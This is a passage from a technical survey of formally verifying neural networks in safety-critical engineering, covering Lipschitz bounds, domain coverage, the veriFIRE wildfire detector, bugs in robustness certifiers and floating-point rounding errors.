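Attacks and linear bounds, which resemble the two steps that ForMuLA combined, left at most 23 points in 1,000 undecided here. A Lipschitz bound would have added little to the local results, because no valid method can prove stability where an attack has found a violation, and linear bounds had already proved stability at nearly all the other points in about two seconds.

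More than four in ten points failed, and longer training didn't help. Some of these failures may come from the test rather than the network. Suppose a stress equals three times one load minus twice another, and both loads are 20. The stress is then 20, so the 5% band allows it to change by 1. Raising the first load by 5% and lowering the second by 5% changes the true stress to 3 × 21 − 2 × 19 = 25, so even a perfect network would fail. If stress is proportional to the loads, a 5% band is wide enough only where all the loads push the stress in the same direction.

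The band also narrows abruptly above a predicted stress of 10. A prediction of 10 may move by 1, but one of 10.1 may move by only 0.505. Ducoffe and colleagues found that most violations occurred above 10, and they suggest investigating whether looser limits are feasible. As with the flight-time targets, no correct network can meet a stability requirement stricter than the physics allows.

Ducoffe and colleagues state that their technique verifies a finite number of points and does not prove global robustness. If every load ranged from −1 to 1, 1,000 verified boxes, one around each point, would together fill less than one part in 10²⁷⁸ of the domain. The test points are statistically representative of the operating domain. If they are also independent, the first row of the table implies, with 95% confidence, that 53% to 59% of operating points are stable.

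### When a sensitivity bound yields correctness

Novello's problem, bounding the largest error a Lipschitz network can make, has a useful answer for a whole domain if the labelled samples are close enough together. Suppose that every input x lies within a distance δ of some sample s, that the network's error at each sample is at most e, and that the network and the true function have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g. The error at x is then at most

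e + (L_f + L_g)δ.

The bearing study left this kind of analytical limit to future work. An engineer can solve the limit for δ to find how dense the samples must be.

Suppose the error at the samples is at most 0.01, both constants are 2, and the specification allows an error of 0.05. Then δ = (0.05 − 0.01)/4 = 0.01. If each input ranges from 0 to 1 and distances are in the maximum norm, each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.02, so the grid needs 50 samples along each axis. No other arrangement needs fewer samples in total, because the combined volume of the cubes must be at least that of the domain.

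The last column of the table is for a system that rounds each input x to the nearest sample s before the network runs. The network's output at x then equals its output at s, so the term L_f δ disappears and δ can be 0.02. Cofer lists such rounding among the tools for simple systems.

| Inputs | Samples needed | Samples needed with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 625 |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 390,625 |
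| 20 | about 10³⁴ | about 10²⁸ |

Reducing the network's sensitivity can't make the case with 20 inputs feasible. Even if L_f were zero, the samples would have to be as dense as in the last column, because the true function would still vary between them. A designer can choose L_f during training but not L_g, which is a property of the bearing, the aircraft or the road.

A more basic problem for bearings is that the argument assumes the input determines the true answer. Two bearings with identical readings can fail at different times, for example if one has a hidden flaw. If they fail 40 hours apart, any estimate is wrong by at least 20 hours for one of them, however many samples there are. Labels are also hard to get, because a bearing's true remaining life is known only once it has worn out. Each bearing supplies many windows, but they all lie along a single path through the input space.

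### Why a classifier also needs separated classes

For a classifier, the true answer jumps from one class to another, so no finite L_g exists and the bound does not apply. A minimum distance between classes can be used instead. Suppose real readings from different classes are always at least 0.1 apart, the network classifies every sample correctly with a certified radius above 0.04, and every real reading lies within 0.04 of a sample. Each reading then has the same true class as its sample, because readings from different classes are never that close. It also has the same predicted class, because it lies within the certified radius, so the prediction is correct.

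Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, rely on a similar assumption. They cite a study of image datasets in which images of different classes were at least 2r apart, with r typically three to seven times the radius used in robustness studies. The study covered only the images in those datasets, so closer pairs may exist outside them.

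Separated classes also require gaps in the operating domain. If a bearing can pass smoothly from healthy to worn, its readings pass through a point where the correct label changes. Readings just before and after that point are almost identical, so no sampling density can separate the two classes there. To address this, the specification can define an intermediate state in which either answer is acceptable.

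### Dividing the domain into regions

A uniform grid wastes samples where the function is nearly flat. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a later method from Collins, in which software divides the input space into regions of different sizes. For each region, an abstract interpretation tool tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout the region. Where the proof fails, the software collects or generates new data and splits the region further. Clavière reports that the method verified a network for an avionics function.

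The saving can be large when there are few inputs. In the two-input example, suppose that L_f + L_g is 4 in a tenth of the square and 1 elsewhere. The flat part needs cells with sides of 0.08 instead of 0.02, so the total falls from 2,500 samples to about 390. With 20 inputs, the steep tenth alone would still need about 10³³ samples. The method is therefore meant for functions with few, well-defined and bounded inputs.

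A proof about every point in a region also needs some limit on how the true function behaves between samples. Engineers can have that limit when the network replaces a calculation they already know. Cofer considers such networks a promising place to start, since some aviation networks are not strictly necessary and only save memory or computing time. Cofer would also limit the first safety-critical networks to a few sensor inputs, each a single number with a known minimum and maximum, and exclude images.

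Software that keeps splitting regions must also stop eventually. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) proves that a verifier called VERAPAK does. The proof treats the outcome of each attempted verification as unpredictable, so it holds regardless of how well the underlying tool performs.

Dividing each input's range separately can include many combinations that never occur. *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, by Liu, also at Collins, treats this as a central difficulty because a violation outside the operating domain is irrelevant to certification. For example, if two indicators between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 0.1, the real readings lie within only 19% of the square of possible values. Liu proposes replacing the box of input ranges with the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains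 every data point. Current verifiers accept such shapes directly. The hull would remove most of the empty part of this square, but it would include the empty space inside a curved path, such as the one a bearing may follow as it wears.

### Covering the states of the world instead

The number of inputs matters less if engineers divide up the situations that produce them. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested this on a network that estimates a camera's position from an image of a road. The image has 1,024 pixels, far too many for a grid. But in their simulated scene only the camera's sideways offset and its viewing angle vary, so two numbers determine the whole image. Their algorithm, Tiler, works as follows:

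1. Divide the range of offsets and angles into small cells.
2. For each cell, compute the range of values that each pixel can take.
3. Use exact search to find the range of outputs the network can give for those pixel values.
4. Compare this range with the true offsets and angles in the cell. The largest possible difference is the error bound for the cell.

The calculation used 960,000 cells and took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units, or about 63 cm on the suggested scale, over a range of 4 m. For 99% of the cells, the bound was at most 13 cm. Direct sampling found errors as large as 46 cm, so the overall bound was not very loose. The angle error never exceeds 7.13° over a range of 120°, and sampling found errors up to 4.08°.

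These figures are limits on the distance from the true answer. They hold even when several camera positions could have produced the same image, because Yang and Rinard define the error as the largest difference from any of those positions. The same definition would work for two bearings with identical readings, although the bound would be wide.

The proof depends on an exact model of how the camera forms an image, and the simulated road has no shadows, rain or other vehicles. Yang and Rinard also know of no practical way to decide whether the model could produce a given image. For a bearing, the state might consist of wear depth, speed, load and temperature. With so few variables, engineers could divide the state space into cells, but they would need a trustworthy model of how the variables determine the indicators.

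*Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) applies the idea to a network that estimates the fuel in an aircraft's tank. At each fuel level, the analysis searches over the aircraft's roll and pitch for the largest error. The proved error limits were much higher than the errors found by random sampling. To find out why, the researchers ran the exact physical model at the worst point the optimizer had found in each cell. The errors there were close to the proved limits, so most of the gap arose because sampling had missed the worst cases.

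### From local robustness to a failure probability

When nobody can cover the whole domain, a safety case can still limit how often the network fails. Dong and colleagues define a classifier's reliability by its probability of misclassifying a random input in service. This requires an *operational profile*, a probability distribution that describes how often each input occurs. If the domain consists of cells, the failure probability is

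λ = Σ (probability of the cell) × (share of the cell's inputs that the network misclassifies).

Dong and colleagues estimate the profile from data and estimate the share of misclassified inputs around each data point. They count an answer as right only if it matches the true label. They applied the method to underwater and ground vehicles.

A Lipschitz certificate can be used with this formula to bound λ. A cell's misclassified share is zero if the network classifies the cell's sample correctly, the certified radius covers the cell, and the true class is the same throughout the cell. In the worst case, the network misclassifies everything in the remaining cells, so λ is at most their total probability.

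If the certified cells account for 99% of the inputs in service, the failure probability λ is at most 1%, which is too high for most safety functions. Testing the other cells can lower this limit. If 3,000 random tests there produce no failure, the failure rate in those cells is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence, and λ is at most about 0.001%. Without a certificate, the same number of failure-free tests spread over the whole domain would only limit λ to about 0.1%. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) shows more generally that verified regions can tighten statistical limits on a network's error, by an amount that depends on the probability that an input falls in those regions. The paper leaves practical application to future work.

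Dong and colleagues prefer estimating the share of errors in each cell to proving that there are none. They argue that such a proof is neither necessary nor realistic, because some risk is acceptable in every application. This is reasonable for bearings, where most disturbances are noise and nobody is choosing the most harmful one. It is less convincing for a radar that an opponent may attack, as the micro-Doppler experiments showed.

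The result also depends on the accuracy of the operational profile. Estimating the probability distribution over 20 inputs is limited by the same shortage of data as covering them with samples. The profile can also change, for instance when an airline moves its aircraft to a hotter region. The certificates for individual cells remain valid after such a move, but the certified cells may then account for 90% of the inputs instead of 99%. That would raise the limit on λ tenfold, even if the failure rate in the other cells stayed the same.

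## Infrared fire detection: verifying what the operator needs

Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, is working with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to verify its airborne infrared wildfire detector. In *veriFIRE*, the project's first paper, Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022) explain that verification tools mostly prove that slight perturbations leave a classification unchanged. They report that potential clients found this kind of property "of limited interest", whereas stability was one of the main requirements for the bearing estimator. Clients wanted other guarantees, for example that a system that detects a small fire in a scene will also detect a stronger one there.

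Ideally, Amir and colleagues would prove that the system recognizes every possible fire in every possible image, but they found this hard to state rigorously, so they looked for properties that follow from how a fire appears to the sensor. The project's second paper, also called *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), tested two such properties on recorded backgrounds.

### From infrared frames to an alarm

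A first network searches the infrared images for suspicious areas. For each area, a second network takes a 25 × 25 pixel crop from two consecutive frames and returns a score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Refaeli and colleagues verified the second network, which has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 92,481 parameters.

The network detects new fires, so the earlier frame shows only the background. A simulator adds a fire signal to the later frame of a real flight recording, so the engineers know the true answer for every crop. They set τ by running the detector on many recordings without fires and choosing a value that meets the required false-alarm rate.

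### Two requirements and their encodings

The first requirement concerns stronger fires. Let b be a background, t the pattern of a fire, and f(s) the score when the simulator adds s times the pattern to the background. In 2022 the requirement was that f never falls as s rises. The 2026 version compares each score only with the one at s = 1:

f(s) ≥ f(1) for all s between 1 and 2.

This is weaker because a detector can pass the test and miss a stronger fire than one it finds. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the score is 0.4 at s = 1, 0.6 at s = 1.3 and 0.45 at s = 1.6. The detector can pass even though it finds the fire at s = 1.3 and misses the stronger one at s = 1.6.

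Verifiers take a network and a range for each of its inputs. Refaeli and colleagues therefore put an extra layer in front of the detector, with the fire pattern as its weights and the background as its bias. This layer computes the crop from s, which is the combined network's only input.

The second requirement concerns blur. An early fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its energy over about 5 × 5 pixels. The spread depends on where in the central pixel the fire lies and on a blur parameter σ, which differs between sensors of the same model because of manufacturing tolerances. For each background, the score must stay at or above τ for every position in the pixel, every σ in a specified range and every intensity from I₀ to I₁. I₀ is the lowest intensity the detector handled satisfactorily in random tests, and I₁ comes from the sensor's limits.

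The sensor's manufacturer supplies a function that computes the blur, but the function contains operations that verifiers do not support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a network with 18,521 parameters to approximate it. This network turns position, σ and intensity into 25 pixel values, a fixed layer adds them to the background, and the detector scores the result.

Both encodings describe a change by its physical cause, as 3DCertify did with the angle of a lidar scan. The crop has 1,250 pixel values, but only one or four numbers vary, so the permitted changes can be large without including images that no fire could produce. *DeepCert* (2021) treated haze similarly, replacing each pixel value x with (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze and ε is its strength. This formula is linear in ε for a fixed image, so the same kind of extra layer could represent it.

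Robustness to camera motion is harder to verify because pixel values depend nonlinearly on the motion. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives a closed formula for the pixel values in terms of the camera's position and orientation, so it doesn't need an imitation network like the one for blur. Its bounds were up to 7% tighter than in earlier work, and a test on a runway classifier showed that the classifier was vulnerable to camera motion.

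### Results

Refaeli and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with exact search, on one query per background.

| | Stronger fire | Blur, position and intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that vary | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 (56.4%) | 548 (27.3%) |
| Refuted | 877 (43.6%) | 212 (10.5%) |
| Undecided after four hours | 0 | 1,251 (62.2%) |
| Mean time for a proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
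| Mean time for a refutation | 212 s | 43.5 s |

The 877 refutations in the first column are not necessarily missed fires. A fall from 0.97 to 0.96 violates the requirement but leaves the alarm on. The two sides of the inequality are equal at s = 1, so even a tiny fall just above that point violates it. Refaeli and colleagues do not say how large the falls were or how many crossed the threshold.

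A refutation in the second column is more serious, because it means the detector misses a fire of intensity I₀ or higher. At least one background in ten has a combination of position, blur and intensity at which the detector misses the fire, although random tests had suggested that I₀ was strong enough to be detected. The count does not measure how often such combinations occur in flight. The engineers examine the counterexamples for problematic backgrounds and fire patterns, and use them to choose new training data.

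The paper is inconsistent about the number of blur queries. The setup describes 1,698 backgrounds, but the outcomes add up to 2,011. The reported mean time of 2,188 seconds also matches 2,011 queries, but only if every timeout counts as zero seconds. If each timeout counts as the four hours it used, the mean rises to about 11,150 seconds (3.1 hours) and the total to more than 6,200 GPU-hours.

The extra dimensions partly explain the difference in difficulty. When a verifier has to split the input region, halving the range of s gives two pieces, while halving all four ranges in a blur query gives 16.

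### How far a Lipschitz bound reaches

A Lipschitz bound can prove that a score stays above the threshold. The detector has a single output, so the condition is simply

score − L × change ≥ τ.

Making the fire s times stronger changes the input by (s − 1)‖t‖, where ‖t‖ is the Euclidean length of the fire pattern. If the original score is 0.9, the alarm threshold is 0.5 and L‖t‖ = 0.3, the score at s = 2 is at least 0.6, so the alarm stays on.

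But this value of L‖t‖ is too low for a working detector. If the background alone scores 0.1 and adding the fire raises the score to 0.9, the score changes by 0.8 over a distance of ‖t‖, so L‖t‖ is at least 0.8. The guaranteed score at s = 2 is then at most 0.1. In general, the guaranteed score at s = 2 cannot exceed the background's score, so if the background alone does not trigger the alarm, no global Lipschitz bound can prove that a detected fire stays detected when its intensity doubles. In this example, the guarantee extends to s = 1.5 at most.

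A local bound can be tighter because it covers only intensities between 1 and 2, which excludes the steep rise in score from no fire to a detected one. It still can't prove the requirement that Refaeli and colleagues tested, because a Lipschitz bound limits increases and decreases in the score equally. The lowest score it guarantees at intensity s is f(1) − L‖t‖(s − 1), which is below f(1) for every s above 1 unless L is zero.

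The blur requirement suits a Lipschitz bound better because it involves only the threshold, and its four parameters are few enough to cover with a grid. Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1, the score moves by at most 5 times the largest parameter change, and the score at every grid point is at least 0.1 above τ. Changing each parameter by up to 0.02 from a grid point then cannot push the score below τ, so 25⁴ = 390,625 points cover the whole range. One run of the detector takes about 3.8 million multiplications, so a graphics processor could check one background in seconds.

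The number of grid points grows with the fourth power of the Lipschitz bound. A bound ten times as large would need 3.9 billion runs, or about 25 minutes at ten trillion multiplications per second. Increasing the bound by another factor of ten would take nearly six months. Local bounds for small cells would help, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* notes that for small enough regions they can be computed very accurately in polynomial time. The approach could also use the manufacturer's blur function directly if someone can bound how fast that function changes.

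### A constraint with a direction

To prove that the score never falls, a constraint has to include the sign of the change. Let Δs be the difference between two intensities and Δf the difference between their scores. The requirement is

Δf × Δs ≥ 0,

while the Lipschitz condition is L²(Δs)² − (Δf)² ≥ 0. Both are quadratic in Δs and Δf, with the matrices

```
Lipschitz bound         Score never falls
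[ L²    0 ]             [ 0   1 ]
[ 0    −1 ]             [ 1   0 ]
```

Turning the network upside down changes the sign of Δf × Δs but leaves the Lipschitz condition as it was.

The local semidefinite program of Hashemi and colleagues can use either matrix as its target. A proof would cover every pair of intensities in the range, which is the stronger requirement of 2022. The target Δf × Δs ≥ −η(Δs)² would also allow f to fall by at most η per unit of intensity. Minimizing η would give the engineers an upper limit on the size of the falls, which the 877 refutations do not provide.

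For a network with one hidden layer and s as its only input, the resulting semidefinite program reduces to a simple sum. Let vᵢ be the weight into neuron i and wᵢ the weight out of it, and let the neuron's slope lie between αᵢ and βᵢ. The program can prove that the score never falls exactly when

Σ min(αᵢwᵢvᵢ, βᵢwᵢvᵢ) ≥ 0.

A ReLU that is always on contributes wᵢvᵢ, and one that is always off contributes zero. One that may switch contributes the smaller of wᵢvᵢ and zero. For the saturating sensor, these contributions add up to −1 when x can take any value but to 0 when x is restricted to x ≥ 0, so only the local proof succeeds.

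The sum takes the worst case for every undecided neuron at once, counting all the negative contributions and none of the positive ones. Suppose the neurons that stay on between s = 1 and s = 2 give a slope of 3, while ten neurons with a contribution of 0.4 and ten with −0.4 switch on within that range. The sum is 3 − 10 × 0.4 = −1, so the proof fails. If one neuron of each kind switches on in each tenth of the range, splitting the range into tenths leaves only one undecided negative neuron per piece. The contributions of those already switched on cancel, so the sum is 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 in every piece and the proof succeeds.

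### Are current relaxations tight enough?

No published work has applied the one-sided constraint to the fire detector, but experiments on similar networks give some indication of what to expect. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several verifiers on image classifiers they had trained to have a small product bound. The table gives the share of images that each method proved both correctly classified and robust within a Euclidean radius fixed for each network. The last column gives an upper limit on that share, obtained by attacking the networks.

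| Network | α-CROWN | Product bound | LipSDP | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional | 0% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Photographs, small convolutional | 6% | 33% | 33.5% | 43.5% | 52.5% |
| Photographs, large convolutional | 2.5% | 47.5% | too slow | 63.5% | 72.5% |

LipSDP took about an hour on each of the two smaller networks and barely improved on the product bound, partly because training had already made that bound small and left less room for improvement. For the small photograph classifier, Chiu and colleagues also had to split the network into two-layer pieces.

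SDP-CROWN did much better because it computes bounds around one image at a time. It improves linear bound propagation with a semidefinite relaxation that needs only one extra parameter per layer. Local information also helped in an example by Hashemi and colleagues, where replacing a global bound of 14.4 with a local one of 6.75 more than doubled the certified radius of a digit classifier.

The poor results of α-CROWN, which uses linear bounds without the search, do not apply to the fire detector. Linear bound propagation encloses a Euclidean ball in a box, and with n inputs the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The queries in *veriFIRE* already use a line segment or a box, so this loss of precision does not occur.

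Size is another obstacle. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit for existing semidefinite methods at about 10,000 neurons, and the fire detector has almost 40,000, counting each output of a convolution as one. But if the fire affects only the central 5 × 5 pixels, only about 6,000 neurons can change. The rest keep the same values and cancel in the differences. If solving time grows with the cube of the network's size, as in Fazlyab and colleagues' timings, one semidefinite program with 6,000 neurons would take about an hour and a half, compared with four minutes for α,β-CROWN. The max-pooling layers would also need their own constraints, as sorting activations do.

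Bounding the slope itself takes less computation. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, apply linear bound propagation to the network's derivative. The largest absolute value in the resulting range is a local Lipschitz bound. If the whole range is positive, the output increases with the input throughout the region. The same computation therefore supports both kinds of proof, because the range retains the slope's sign until the absolute value is taken.

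Shi and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. They varied one input over its full range and held the others fixed, much like the intensity queries. They proved that the score rises for 98 of 100 people when working hours vary, 58 when education varies, 40 for age and 5 for capital gains. The remaining cases are undecided, because the score may not always rise or the bound may be too loose to prove that it does. These figures suggest that current relaxations can prove a steep rise but not a slight one. A fire detector's score may level off near its maximum for strong fires. The slope is then close to zero, and even a small error in its lower bound makes the proof fail.

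No solver can avoid this difficulty in every case. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking the monotonicity of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, the same complexity as certifying robustness. Existing robustness solvers can therefore check monotonicity, with the same risk of very long searches. Refaeli and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by fixing the background and the fire pattern, so that only one number varies. A proof for every background and every fire, which Amir and colleagues call global consistency, would have to let all 1,250 pixel values vary.

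### Building the rise into the network

A Lipschitz bound can guarantee a rise if the network contains a part that rises at least as fast as the rest can fall. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, use this to build networks of the form

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the chosen inputs),

where g is a network that changes by at most λ times the sum of the absolute input changes. The slope of g in each input lies between −λ and λ, so the slope of f in each chosen input lies between 0 and 2λ. The output can never fall when a chosen input rises, and no verifier is needed. The LHCb experiment at CERN used such a network in 2022 to decide in real time which particle collisions to record.

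In a fire detector, the chosen inputs could be the pixels of the later frame. If the fire pattern has no negative values, the score could then never fall as the fire grew, whatever the background or intensity. Consistency would therefore be global, without the limit at s = 2.

This design could cause more false alarms because it makes the score rise with the brightness of every pixel separately, whereas the requirement is only that the score rises along fire patterns. The score would never fall when the surroundings brightened, so the network could not use a bright neighbourhood as evidence against a fire. A patch of sunlit rock would score at least as high as a single hot pixel of the same brightness in darker surroundings.

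### What a verified case leaves open

Each proof applies to one recorded background, including its noise, so it would not cover the slightly different pixel values from another pass over the same forest. A Lipschitz bound could cover these differences because they are small. Suppose the verifier proves a score of at least τ + m for every permitted fire, and noise changes the crop by a Euclidean length of at most r. If the score has Lipschitz bound L, it stays at or above τ as long as Lr ≤ m. The bound then has to cover only the noise, while the verifier handles the large changes in intensity and blur.

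The same margin could cover errors in the learned blur model. Refaeli and colleagues checked that these errors were below the sensor's noise level on training and validation data, but they did not prove a limit for the whole range of positions, blurs and intensities. They plan to verify the blur model. An error below the noise level can still matter if it is in a direction the detector is sensitive to, and unlike noise, it is the same every time. Counterexamples are easier to check, because an engineer can run the manufacturer's function at the point the verifier found.

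The proofs also begin after the first network has proposed a crop. If that network overlooks a fire, the second never receives it.

Neither requirement covers false alarms, because every query contains a fire. A detector that always gave a score of 1 would pass every query and raise an alarm on every crop. Only the threshold τ limits false alarms, and the evidence for it is statistical. Lowering τ would turn some of the 212 refuted blur cases into proofs without improving the detector, so the number of verified cases means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

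## When the certifier or the arithmetic is wrong

The certified radius M / (√2 L) is valid only if L is a true upper bound and the network computes with exact real numbers. The program that calculates L can have bugs. The sensor's processor also rounds the result of almost every operation, so the network in service differs slightly from the one in the proof. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that α,β-CROWN and Marabou also assume exact arithmetic. The proofs for the fire detector and the parking agent therefore don't account for rounding either.

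### An estimate of L that is too low

In 2021 Leino and colleagues released a certifier and a method for training networks to have large certified radii. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make this certifier certify inputs that are not robust.

One problem involves power iteration, which the certifier uses to estimate each layer's spectral norm. Power iteration starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and measures how much the matrix M stretches the result. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that M stretches most. Because M stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, the estimate approaches the true value from below, but a safe certificate needs an upper bound.

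Suppose M doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. Power iteration from (1, 1) gives estimates of 1.581, then 1.955, then 1.997. From (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1, so the claimed radius is twice the valid one.

A bug made the underestimate worse. After each step, the program divides v by its length to rescale it to length 1, but first adds 10⁻⁹ to that length to avoid dividing by zero. If M is a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one step shrinks v from length 1 to 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ then gives a length of 0.09 instead of 1. For this weight the program returned a norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, almost 6% too low.

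An attacker can exploit this by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which barely changes the network's true Lipschitz constant. Tobler and colleagues did this to an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits. The certifier then certified 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the 10,000 images, they found a perturbation within that radius that changed the classification.

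The second flaw was in how the program compared scores. An input that gives every class the same score lies on a decision boundary, so its certified radius should be zero, but the program accepted it at any radius. The third flaw was rounding, which made the computed L equal to 0 when the weights were about 10⁻³⁸, so every radius was infinite.

### A certifier with a proof

Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, and the spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of that of M. The program therefore replaces M with MᵀM several times, computes the Frobenius norm, and takes as many square roots as there were replacements.

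| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

The certifier is written in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what each routine must guarantee and a checker tries to prove it. For Gram iteration, the guarantee is that the returned number is at least the spectral norm. The program calculates with exact fractions. To keep them short, it cuts the matrix entries to 16 decimal places at every step and adds a bound on the resulting error. The proof assumes some standard mathematics, including the two facts above.

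For each pair of classes, the program bounds how fast the gap between their scores can change. It uses the product bound, with the last layer's spectral norm replaced by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. The program certifies an answer if the gap to every rival j exceeds the radius times L_j, the bound for that pair. Certifying one answer takes about 8 milliseconds, but computing the bounds takes much longer.

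| Images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| Small photographs | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

On the same networks, the verified certifier's safe bounds lowered certified accuracy by at most 0.22 percentage points compared with the older certifier. The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which partly explains the poor result on photographs. Tobler and colleagues consider the older certifier good enough for training, provided a verified one then certifies the finished network.

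### Checking an SDP solver's answer

LipSDP has a similar weakness, because a semidefinite programming solver stops when its answer is within a numerical tolerance. For the saturating sensor, the matrix inequality has no slack at the exact solution, T = I and ρ = 1. If the solver returns ρ = 0.999999 instead, the inequality fails, so even this small error invalidates the certificate.

The remedy is to loosen the bound slightly and then check the result. With T = 1.01 I and ρ = 1.02, the sensor's matrix has only negative eigenvalues. The bound rises from 1 to 1.01, which reduces the certified radius by 1%.

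A standard check is Cholesky decomposition, which factors a symmetric matrix and fails if the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. The decomposition itself involves rounding, so *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation* (2019), a paper on program verification, adds an explicit margin for it. *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) instead computes a range for every number. It points out that such tests can't confirm an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the slack is necessary.

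The check can also be exact. *A computer-assisted proof of one-cell snaking and lattice trapping* (2026) does this for a problem in another field, and the method would suit LipSDP:

1. Reverse the sign of the LipSDP matrix and scale it to a matrix A of whole numbers. This is possible because a computer stores every weight as a fraction.
2. Use ordinary floating-point Cholesky to propose a triangular matrix B of whole numbers, with no zeros on its diagonal.
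3. Compute C = BABᵀ exactly. Accept the answer only if every diagonal entry of C is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

If C passes, all the eigenvalues of both C and A are positive. A badly chosen B fails the test, so nobody has to trust the calculation that produced B.

Other exact methods scale poorly. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) checks that no principal minor, the determinant of a submatrix with matching rows and columns, is negative. The number of principal minors grows from 7 for a matrix with 3 rows to more than a billion for one with 30. Solvers with unlimited precision avoid numerical error but work only on small problems, according to *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019).

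The Lipschitz tool *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* checks the matrix inequality at every layer and switches to a closed formula if the solver's answer does not satisfy it. The formula cannot fail to converge, but evaluating it still involves rounding.

A solver's output still needs checking even when the solver has been proved correct. In *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming*, Hart (2026) wrote a solver by hand and guided the AI model Claude Fable 5.1 to produce the entire correctness proof, but the proof treats floating-point operations as exact. Checking the matrix also does not catch a mistake in the theorem behind it, such as the one about coupled multipliers in the 2019 LipSDP paper.

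### Rounding inside the network

A Lipschitz bound is usually too high, but Murray, who co-wrote the Dafny certifier, showed that this slack does not cover the small rounding errors in the network's own calculations.

A toy detector shows how a certificate can fail. It adds 1,000,000 to its input x, subtracts 1,000,000, subtracts 0.02, and reports a fire if the result is positive. In exact arithmetic the result is x − 0.02, which has Lipschitz constant L = 1. But float32, the usual 32-bit number format, stores numbers near one million only in steps of 1/16.

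At x = 0.04, the first sum rounds to 1,000,000.0625, so the result is 0.0425 and the certificate covers every change smaller than 0.0425. At x = 0.03, the sum rounds to 1,000,000 and the result is −0.02. This change of 0.01 switches off the alarm, although the exact results, 0.02 and 0.01, are both positive.

Murray built the same trap into the three image classifiers in the table above by giving the last hidden layer biases of between one and four million and the output layer biases that cancel them. Biases have no effect on L, so the trap does not show up in the bound. A search at the radii in the table then refuted the certificates of 24 test images of digits, 204 of clothing and 370 photographs. The altered images were ordinary 8-bit images.

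Unmodified networks are also vulnerable, but only on specially constructed inputs. Murray searched for a point just across a decision boundary, then for the most distant input whose certificate wrongly covered that point. The search produced 30 such pairs for each of the three networks in each of float16, float32 and float64.

The corrected condition subtracts two rounding terms. An answer is robust at radius ε if, for every rival class j,

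computed gap − E₁ − L_j ε − E₂ > 0.

1. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the received input, so the exact gap there is at least the computed gap minus E₁.
2. If the input moves by up to ε, the exact gap falls by at most L_j ε.
3. E₂ bounds the rounding error at the new input, so the computed gap there is lower by at most another E₂.

The argument has to go through exact arithmetic because the rounded output can jump, so L does not bound its changes. In the toy detector, each rounding error is at most 1/32, or about 0.0313. At ε = 0.01, the left side of the condition is 0.0425 − 0.0313 − 0.01 − 0.0313, or about −0.03, so the condition fails and the certificate is correctly withheld.

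For a full network, Murray bounds the rounding error layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by slightly more than its spectral norm and adds new error of its own. The new error grows with the size of the values and with the number of inputs to the layer times the format's relative rounding error. A separate check rules out overflow. Murray verified the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the 2,000 lines of Python that apply it have no such proof.

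The table gives certified accuracy. The last column also uses measurements of the rounding error at each test input, made by running the same network in float64 before deployment.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Float32 | Float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Small photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
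| Particle collisions | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
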